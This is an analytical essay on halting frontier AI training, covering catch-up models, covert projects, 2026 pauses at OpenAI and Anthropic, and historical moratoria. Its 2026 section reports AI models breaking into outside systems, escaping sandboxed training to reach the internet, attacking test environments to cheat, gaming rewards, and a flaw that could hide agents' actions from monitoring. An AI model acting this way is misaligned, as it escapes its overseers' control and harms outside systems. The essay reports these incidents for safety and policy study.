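| Yearly gain from methods | Limit of 10^26 FLOP | Limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.0 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 1.5 years |

The two highest rates are for catch-up. They apply here because developers could still copy models from before the halt, but they are too high for progress beyond the old frontier. Exempt work would therefore first spread existing capability to more developers, and would raise the best known capability only later and more slowly. Because much of this would happen in public, it would shorten the delay caused by the halt more than it would add to a jump in capability when the halt ends.

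The limit on unmonitored chips would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. They calculate that if methods improve threefold a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks to a third each year. The limit would then have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three.

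Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery during a halt could make the limits obsolete with little warning, which is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as training. Inspectors under their agreement would also check that permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. The higher rates in the table therefore apply to a halt that leaves research unrestricted. A fixed limit would last much longer under an effective research ban.

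### How far behind the followers are

A country outside the halt could also overtake the countries that stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that China trails the United States by about four to eight months in raw capability, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months. They expect a pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, to last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer catches up.

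The AI Futures Project's two figures differ because halting the leader also slows the companies that copy it. The project thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods Americans discovered. Once the leader stops, its followers gradually run out of things to copy and have to rely on their own research.

Gan turns this into a formula. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount of the gap through its own research and a fixed share of what remains by borrowing. If u is the ratio of borrowed progress to its own progress when the leader halts, then

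catch-up time / present lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With no borrowing the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. For the same follower to need 12 months, u must be about 3.9, which means borrowing supplies 80 percent of its progress. For catching up to still take 12 months, that share would have to be 94 percent with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag.

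Nobody has measured the share directly. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so it can't serve as evidence for them. If Chinese companies depend less on American work than the group believes, a halt by the United States alone would gain less than a year. In a version of Gan's model where the follower has as much compute as the leader and borrows nothing from it, the follower closes a six-month lag in 4.4 months because its research capacity keeps growing.

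The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Pausing to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most. In Gan's model, halving the rate of borrowing gives a halted leader another 2.9 months, compared with 1.3 months from halving the growth of the follower's research capacity.

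A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win the race. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that advances throughout a 36-month pause passes the frozen frontier and then has no more of the leader's advances to borrow. Because it has less compute, its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. A government might not be willing to rely on that calculation while a rival pulls ahead.

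### The October 2026 manuscripts

OpenAI made hidden capability public on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Four days after the release, 42 percent had complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and OpenAI had withdrawn three papers.

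OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Once the model existed, it took little computing to produce years' worth of mathematical news in one day.

OpenAI had disclosed the model's existence four weeks earlier in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announced a solution to a famous problem about the motion of fluids. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) that a chart published at the time showed the model solving nearly 48 percent of a selected set of open problems, about three times the best result of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. The rate on the October problems was about 9 percent, so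 the size of the gap probably depends heavily on the problems chosen and the compute spent on each. The gap was still large enough that anyone judging the frontier by public models in August would have underestimated it.

OpenAI's release was also limited. It included the results but not the model or its training methods, and only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning. Rivals learned what was possible and gained some proofs to study or train on, but they couldn't run the system. The release therefore raised the highest publicly known capability much more than it raised what other developers could do.

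The episode is good evidence that internal and public capability can differ widely, but weak evidence about how far a covert project would get in breach of a treaty. OpenAI broke no agreement by keeping the model internal, and it chose when to announce the results. It also had commercial reasons to publicise them, whereas a government hiding forbidden work would usually want to delay any announcement until it had secured an advantage. And because OpenAI is one of the world's largest users of compute, little can be inferred from its model about what a small covert team could build.

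### How discovery can start a race

The Navier–Stokes result also shows how quickly news of hidden progress can provoke a response. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI set its internal model to work on all the ones that were still open, partly because of the rumours and partly because the model had improved so much. Its agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after they started. Two mathematicians, one of them employed by Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and then hurried to release their own results.

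The stakes were mostly prestige, so this is only a loose analogy for governments. But OpenAI acted without a confirmed discovery, and could respond within days because the model and the chips were ready. After a long halt, governments would have the chips ready too.

Gan examines the same choice between two countries that have agreed to pause. In Gan's example, each country values the outcome at 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. A country that discovers cheating in time therefore restarts, because racing is better than waiting, even though both countries end up much worse off than if neither had cheated. The threat of a restart also deters cheating, so the agreement depends on the pause actually ending if cheating is discovered.

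The leader's threat to race if it catches the follower cheating can fail if a race is too dangerous. When Gan uses the risks from the main scenario, in which an immediate race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, because a race is then less likely to end in catastrophe. Safety progress during a halt could therefore make governments more willing to end it.

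Gan assumes that every finding is true. In practice, intelligence about covert projects would often be ambiguous. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Suspicion alone could lead them to end the agreement, even if no covert project exists.

It would also be hard to return to the halt after a discovery. Developers make many copies of a model while training it, and Barnett writes that nobody has solved the problem of proving to another state that every copy is gone. Even a government that confessed, stopped the project and deleted every copy could not prove the deletion, and its rival might restart training just to match a model that no longer existed.

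### What nobody can know about covert work

Investigators can study only the secret projects that somebody has found, so we can't tell from the known cases how many go undetected. Barnett notes that states that bar inspectors from military data centres may also bar them from classified research programmes, and that this is a problem even if no such programme exists, because rivals can't confirm its absence. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist today, but they expect this could change as governments realise how superintelligence would affect their power.

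Better monitoring would reduce the uncertainty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that states obey limits on research, including some aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits. The list is useful, but it includes no detection rate that a government could use in a calculation.

Monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating may still miss most of it. In Gan's example, the cheapest sufficient monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret project in time. That is enough to deter a country because it would lose so much if caught, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

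Hidden chips are easier to estimate than hidden methods because they are expensive and draw power. But Grok 4's training run needed only about 1 percent of the world's running chips, so a count that was 99 percent complete could still miss a frontier project. Even an exact count would show only how much compute the project had. If its methods could be anywhere from no better than the public ones to 30 times better, estimates of its effective compute would also range over a factor of 30.

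## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their frontier training in the second half of 2026. The pauses were short and voluntary, and both companies continued most of their other work. But no government has halted frontier training, so these pauses are the closest thing to a real test of what happens when a leading developer stops training and starts again.

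Most of the pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, the trial-and-error stage after pre-training that includes reasoning training. Models often run code and use other software during this stage, so one that misbehaves can do damage long before its developer releases it.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August (two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run) | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Smaller runs, tests, other research, customer products |
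| Anthropic, around August (several weeks) | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Customer products, internal use of finished models |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Security testing by AI agents, customer products |
| Anthropic, November to January or later | Pre-training of its next generation of models | Customer products, safety research |

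### The summer pauses

In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. OpenAI immediately paused any research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let projects resume one at a time as it secured them.

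By 7 August, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. That summer it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

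*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August while holding back some smaller experiments. By then, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that ran model-written code, and automated monitors to check what models did and, where possible, how they reasoned. If staff could not rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also wanted better evidence of *alignment*, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. In one evaluation, it gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

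These requirements reduced the compute available for training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it monitors. A company whose compute quadruples every year gains about 12 percent in a month, so a month's pause would not add enough compute to cover the monitoring. After a year-long halt, the same company would have four times the compute, and the monitoring would hardly slow it down.

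Anthropic paused some training at about the same time, after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the pause covered higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models and lasted several weeks, during which the company built software to detect attempts to escape or exploit a test environment. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskiest tasks were still waiting for human review.

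Anthropic gives no exact dates, but its pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's. Outsiders could hardly have known this at the time. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just insisted it didn't need to slow down.

Anthropic's researchers also had a strong unreleased model that summer, called Model 2. The company used it "heavily" for coding and other internal work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). In a risk report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic rates Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it offers to selected partners. Researchers planning the next run could still use such models during a pause in training.

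Training inputs can improve during a pause, as in an earlier freeze at Anthropic. In April, the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and engineers used the time to test and repair them. Reviewers flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems, such as being broken or letting a model earn rewards by cheating. Better tasks might make later training more productive, but they might also lower scores that had depended on cheating, so their effect on measured capability is hard to predict.

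### OpenAI's September stop and restart

Despite the August requirements, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The model was supposed to be training in isolation but connected to another company's chatbot, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026).

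OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the stop lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began around 20 September. A Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September. That date may be a misprint, but if it is right, OpenAI kept training for more than two weeks after the incident.

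After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI closed some of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept others for measuring performance, storing logs and checking identities. During the September stop, it used a large amount of compute to have teams of AI agents try to break out of the training environment. 凤凰网 reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of the remaining services that gave them some limited route to the internet. They also found a previously unknown security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

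OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems, tightened its network restrictions and told its suppliers what the agents had found. It then resumed training offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes replacing live internet access with an offline environment. The company plans to keep the internet blocked until it judges its safeguards strong enough.

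Three days before the October restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on the rules, so those rules probably had little influence on the restart.

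OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. Outsiders had only a limited view. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on their trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked this.

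### Anthropic's delayed run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the trained internal numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

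Anthropic continued to offer its existing models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pre-training, reinforcement learning and running models to safety projects. If they stay on those projects, the next run will have more chips but fewer people than it otherwise would.

Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. In the essay, he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he supports slowing down, and Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve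 later ones.

This pause is the closest of the four to the halts in the earlier calculations, because it postpones a large pre-training run while chips keep arriving. In six weeks, Anthropic's compute would grow by about 12 percent at the industry's average rate, or 17 percent if it quadruples every year. Suppose the run would have taken 100 days starting in November and needs the same compute in January. With the extra chips it would take 85 to 90 days, so about a month of the six-week delay would remain. Anthropic could instead train for the full 100 days and release a slightly stronger model six weeks late.

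### Capability scores before and after

The most obvious place to look for a jump is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, held the record at 169. Epoch AI reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had scored 174, and on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about the same.

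The best score rose by five points between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which were about two months apart. Epoch AI estimates that it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point rise would have taken about four months.

That is faster than the trend, but the pauses were too short to explain all of it. Catching up can only restore progress that a pause held back. At 14 points a year, the 11-day stop in September held back at most 0.4 points. Much of OpenAI's research continued through the five weeks in the summer, but even if all its progress had stopped, the total for both pauses would be only about 1.8 points. A gain of about a point is also hard to detect in an index with measurement error, particularly since new records appear only when companies release models.

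It is also unclear which models the pauses affected. OpenAI was already assessing Astra's abilities by 7 August and paused some of its training that summer, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 may be slightly lower than it would have been without a pause. OpenAI says that the larger runs it held back were for "future versions of Astra". GPT-6.2 Astra may have come from one of those runs, but OpenAI does not identify the run in its account. Anthropic does not identify the models delayed by its August pause in its account either. Fable 5.2 was on sale by 9 November, so its score can't reflect the new model that Anthropic plans to start training in January.

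Release dates are a poor guide to when models were trained. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, one day after it disclosed its summer pause. It is very unlikely to have trained the model in that time. OpenAI published its 722 mathematics manuscripts five days after the October restart, but the model that produced them had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in early September, before the pause.

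Safety decisions can also make public scores rise unevenly. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, the public saw the progress of two versions at once. That would look like a sudden rise even if OpenAI's training had advanced steadily.

The companies also paused at mostly different times. Their pauses probably overlapped in August, but Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning before OpenAI stopped in September, and OpenAI had restarted before Anthropic delayed its next run. One company could therefore keep raising the highest known capability while the other waited. This makes the pauses a poor guide to a coordinated halt, after which every leading developer would restart with stored chips and methods.

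### Measuring a restart properly

The companies could answer much of this from their own records. The most useful data would be the start and end dates of each training run, its compute, and scores on the same tests for versions of the model saved before and after a pause. These scores would show whether capability rose faster after the restart, even before a model was released. At least some saved versions exist. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards and went back to a version from three days earlier.

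To show how much delay remained, the companies would need to disclose both their scores and the schedule they had before the pause, including the planned size of each run. Records of how they used their chips during the pause would show whether compute had sat unused or had gone to customers and security tests. The companies would also need to separate the effects of better methods, staff moves and new monitoring costs from those of the pause.

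Outside evaluators could check the records without making trade secrets public. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). A pause that companies announced in advance and let outsiders check would also be much easier to study.

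Before January, Anthropic could still give evaluators the compute budget and expected scores for the run it had planned for November, then let them compare those figures with the delayed run. At the recent trend, six weeks of progress adds only about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, so the evaluators would need more precise measures than the public score.

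## Historical records of technologies that restarted after a stop

The 2026 pauses were too short to show much about catching up, but other technologies have stopped for years and then restarted. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for one that had behaved as people fear AI would after a halt, and found none.

Heninger searched a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in all, for cases that met three conditions. The technology had to depend heavily on some input, as AI does on chips. Something outside the field, such as a war or a new law, had to stop progress while the input kept improving. Progress then had to speed up until the technology was back on its old trend. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

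In a few graphs, progress stalled and then quickly returned to its trend for reasons other than a halt. The capacity of optical cables did this because the next generation of cable needed three design changes at once instead of the usual one. Prohibition looked more promising. Industrial methods improved a great deal while the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, so alcohol might have become suddenly cheaper afterwards. Heninger found no usable cost data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sharp fall in cost.

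The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers kept improving engines during the war and developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years. It didn't quite reach the old trend before pausing again. Record cars attract little money, and Heninger suggests that if they had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier and made progress smoother.

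The survey's "No" is weaker evidence than one would expect from several hundred graphs, because most technologies never had a stop imposed from outside while their main input kept improving. The survey doesn't count how many did, and it mainly shows that such stops are rare. In the one clear case Heninger found, progress sped up afterwards.

Heninger also suggests why catch-up might be rare. Temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has become poorer and weaker. Skilled people leave the field and return slowly. Heninger therefore expects AI progress to resume after a ban at about its old rate or more slowly, if it resumes at all. The argument about lasting bans applies best to ordinary domestic laws, since an agreement between rivals can end in a week, as the nuclear test moratorium did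 in 1961.

### Naval building between the wars

A reader of the survey proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another case. The treaty limited the number and size of battleships the main naval powers could build. The limits leaked in several ways. The United States got better performance from ships of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty. The limits on ships did not cover aircraft, which improved throughout.

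The treaty system ended in 1936. From 1940 to 1945, the US Navy's total tonnage rose from 2.0 to 11.3 million tons. The navy entered the war with eight aircraft carriers and added 141, 27 of them full-sized.

Heninger then looked at tonnage figures for many countries' navies. The American figures seemed to fit the overhang pattern and the Italian ones possibly did, but those of the other great powers did not. Heninger stopped trusting the data after talking to a specialist in naval history. The figures mix warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some seem to be wrong by a factor of ten.

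Better data might not settle the matter, because the United States was building for a war. The specialist doubted that without the war it would have had 30 full-sized carriers by 1945, even if no treaty had ever limited its navy. The treaty is better evidence of how states behave under a limit, since each state looked for improvements the rules did not cover.

### The nuclear test moratorium

From November 1958 to August 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded no nuclear weapons, although their laboratories kept designing them. This is probably the closest historical match to a leaky halt. The official American history is *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* by William Ogle (1985), who had helped run the tests.

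President Eisenhower announced in August 1958 that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a ban with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union agreed to negotiate and stopped testing after 3 November. Neither country had signed anything that bound it to keep its tests suspended. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless Western countries did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

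France had not joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. French weapons were far behind those of the other two countries, so the tests did not advance the frontier, but they gave the Soviet Union an excuse. Its negotiators suggested that France might be testing on behalf of its allies and warned that more French tests could compel the Soviet Union to resume.

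American laboratories continued to do very small experiments during the nuclear testing moratorium. In 1959, Los Alamos scientists calculated that several weapons in service or about to enter it might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident detonated the conventional explosive around the nuclear material at a single point. A full test could have settled the question, but the moratorium ruled that out. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the laboratory instead detonated weapon assemblies with too little plutonium or uranium for a nuclear explosion, adding a little more each time until it detected a chain reaction starting to multiply. Eisenhower approved the series after his government decided that these were not weapon tests.

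Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments from January 1960, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. The most powerful at Los Alamos released as much nuclear energy as 0.4 pounds of high explosive. The experiments confirmed that some weapons were unsafe. Los Alamos could fix one of them immediately, because it happened to have tested a safer version before 1958. For another, it could design a safe version but couldn't work out how powerful it would be, so the fix had to wait until full tests resumed.

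Thorn and Westervelt say the experiments contributed essentially nothing to the design of new weapons. Modern designs get much of their power from *boosting*, a small fusion reaction that starts only after a considerable nuclear explosion has begun. The permitted work therefore improved safety and kept a few people in practice, but it couldn't replace full tests. A cap on AI training would probably block less. The largest of the Los Alamos experiments had about one five-millionth the power of even a one-kiloton explosion, whereas MIRI's proposed limit would allow training runs 1/500 the size of Grok 4's.

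### One slow restart and one fast one

The United States gave up much of its test organisation during the suspension. A 1958 working group, whose findings the State Department has since published, had predicted that the laboratories would decline faster if their staff believed the suspension was permanent. According to Ogle, the country dismantled most of its testing equipment in Nevada and the Pacific. It dissolved the task force for Pacific tests on 30 June 1961, two months before it needed one again. It kept some crews and tunnels in Nevada, largely for other projects such as research on detecting underground explosions.

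American officials also avoided preparations that the press might notice, since these could suggest bad faith in the negotiations. By the end of August 1961, they had not authorised drilling new vertical test shafts. They thought they could carry out perhaps four tests with a reasonable chance of getting useful data.

On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume that autumn (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva. The first public sign came on 28 August, when a Soviet broadcast warned aircraft to keep out of an area over Siberia. The government announced the resumption on 30 August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. Ogle's history records 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (the explosive power of a million tons of TNT).

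The first American test followed on 15 September, underground in Nevada. The rush came at the expense of data, because the official in charge told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than the measurements. Some of the early tests leaked radioactive material into the tunnels, which delayed later ones. By the summer of 1962, the laboratories could reliably get good data. Atmospheric tests in the Pacific did not begin until April 1962, and one high-altitude test there needed four attempts. On the second attempt, the rocket burned on its launch pad and contaminated the pad with plutonium.

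Some of this trouble would have come anyway, because testing underground and at high altitude was fairly new. But the moratorium had lasted almost equally long for both countries, and one had planned its return and chosen the date, while the other had to rebuild part of its organisation in a hurry. This contrast supports Stein-Perlman's point that developers learn by doing, and suggests that they can keep much of their skill if they expect to restart. After an AI halt, whoever had decided in advance to end it might therefore restart fastest.

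Suspicion of secret Soviet tests had weakened the moratorium on nuclear testing before the Soviet Union broke it. The physicist Edward Teller said publicly that Soviet scientists had been testing underground all along. A White House panel reported in August 1961 that secret tests were feasible, but that no evidence showed whether any had taken place. By then a poll had found that Americans favoured resuming tests by more than two to one, even if the Soviet Union did not.

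### New weapons or designs that had waited

The weapons tested in the Soviet series could have been much better ones developed during the moratorium, or mostly a backlog of older designs. A panel of American weapons scientists, the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, examined the evidence, including radioactive debris, between November 1961 and January 1962. Its chairman was Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs. Twelve of the tests had yields of roughly 1.5 to 5 megatons. The declassified parts of the group's report allow nine of these to be sorted as follows.

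| Bethe panel's finding | Yields (megatons) |
|---|---|
| Apparently a proof test of a device from 1958 | 1.6, 2.3, 2.7 |
| Very similar to a test in 1958 | 4.7 |
| Modest but significant improvement on 1958 | 1.5, 2.0 |
| Debris markedly different from that of the tests above | 2.9, 4.6, 5.1 |

Four of the nine look like work held back until it was allowed. The other five suggest that Soviet laboratories had kept improving their designs without full tests. The panel also found signs of boosting in more than half of the small explosions from which it had debris, and concluded that the Soviet Union now had a variety of boosted weapons. It thought the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American light-warhead technology.

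The speed of the 1961 series reflects a large and well-prepared programme at least as much as work stored up during the moratorium. The 45 tests would have come to only 16 a year if spread over the moratorium's 34 months, so the pace also looks like a backlog. But the Soviet Union tested almost as fast in 1962, when it had no long halt to make up for. It began another series on 5 August and had set off about 30 more devices by the time the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962) met in early October.

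The largest explosion, on 30 October 1961, is the best example of inputs that built up unused. As Wellerstein describes, Soviet engineers prepared a giant bomb in 1956, probably of 20 to 30 megatons, but officials postponed the test and later scrapped everything except the casing. In February 1958, two younger physicists successfully tested a more efficient hydrogen bomb design. After Khrushchev's decision in July 1961, a team combined the stored casing with the newer design. Within four months it had built a bomb designed for 100 megatons, more than twice the power of the earlier one at the same size and weight. The team tested it at half strength, and published figures for the yield run from 50 to 63 megatons.

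This was a real jump in the size of the largest explosion, but the moratorium explains only part of it. The previous record, a 15-megaton American test, dated from 1954, and the Soviet Union could have tried to beat it in 1956. The record had not been rising steadily before the halt, so there was no trend to catch up with. The bomb's military value was also doubtful. Smithsonian Magazine's *King of the Bombs* quotes an article in which two of the bomb's designers called it "a one-time demonstration of force". But Wellerstein argues that the Kennedy administration took it more seriously as a weapon than it admitted.

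Early reports on the Soviet test series were more alarming than later assessments. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* reported giant Soviet strides in hydrogen bombs and warned that the United States might fall behind. In February 1963, the NSAM 205 Committee (1963), which advised the US government on the Soviet tests, found that recent advances in weapons below a megaton were of no major military significance. In July, CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963) put the Soviet Union ahead in explosive power per pound for very large weapons, but about level with the United States between 2 and 10 megatons. In August, the NSAM 205 Committee said much the same about smaller weapons as it had in February, though it accepted that two years of tests had given the Soviet Union better warheads for battlefield and defensive use. The government was by then asking the Senate to approve a test ban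 treaty, so it had some reason to play down Soviet gains, but the February finding came before that treaty existed.

### How much time the moratorium bought

The moratorium delayed the proof test for the 1958 Soviet devices by almost three years, close to its full length. It probably delayed the newer designs less, because scientists could improve those on paper while they waited. In the terms used earlier for AI, the 1958 devices resumed where they had stopped and the newer designs partly caught up. The available records don't allow a more exact figure, because the United States still keeps secret most of the panel's estimates of the Soviet weapons' weights, which would be the natural measure of progress.

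Delaying tests also doesn't necessarily delay weapons. In a statement that Ogle's editors quote, Robert Thorn of Los Alamos recalled that the laboratory certified some weapons during the moratorium without ever testing them. Later tests showed that some worked and others did not. Thorn blamed the failures on too much faith in the laboratory's theory and design calculations. The editors believe that much of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s if the halt had continued. They were veterans of weapons testing who thought tests were necessary, so their view may be too gloomy. But the failures support the earlier warning about AI methods that nobody has tried at full scale.

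By 1961 the moratorium had held back fairly little progress, at least on the American side. That July, Los Alamos director Norris Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark told the White House that they expected new tests to bring perhaps a doubling of explosive power per pound in large weapons and some gain in efficiency in small ones. By contrast, frontier AI training runs would grow 25-fold in two years at their recent rate. Bomb design was a more mature technology in 1961 than AI is now, so a short stop held back less progress than it would in AI.

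The pressure to test still grew during the moratorium. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) concluded that Soviet technical reasons for testing, including missile defence, had increased as the moratorium went on. The White House panel thought no single American test was urgent, but it advised against continuing the moratorium for about as long again, because warheads would not advance while every other kind of military technology did. In Gan's model of an AI halt, the pressure also grows over time, because each extra month of chip growth makes cheating more rewarding.

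Wellerstein gives more weight to the Berlin crisis and to Khrushchev's wish to look strong in front of a new American president than to technical need, which probably did not decide the date. The moratorium did lead to a more durable agreement, the 1963 treaty that moved American, British and Soviet tests underground but did not ban them. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that the pressures for testing on both sides ended the moratorium and also shaped this treaty.

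### Virus research that restarted under review

Biologists have twice resumed risky work under stricter rules than before the stop. In the first case, which Heninger describes, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt in 1974 to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with a ban on some experiments and guidelines for the others. Regulators have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but the field is still more tightly controlled than it was before 1974.

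The second case began in October 2014, when the White House announced a pause in US government funding for *gain-of-function* research, meaning experiments that could make a virus more dangerous or better at spreading. The pause covered work that might reasonably be expected to have either effect on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses in mammals. Researchers could still study and test natural strains if they didn't expect the work to make them more dangerous. Officials could also exempt individual projects, and over the next three years they allowed about half of the roughly 20 stopped projects to resume. The government asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily, but the rule did not bind them.

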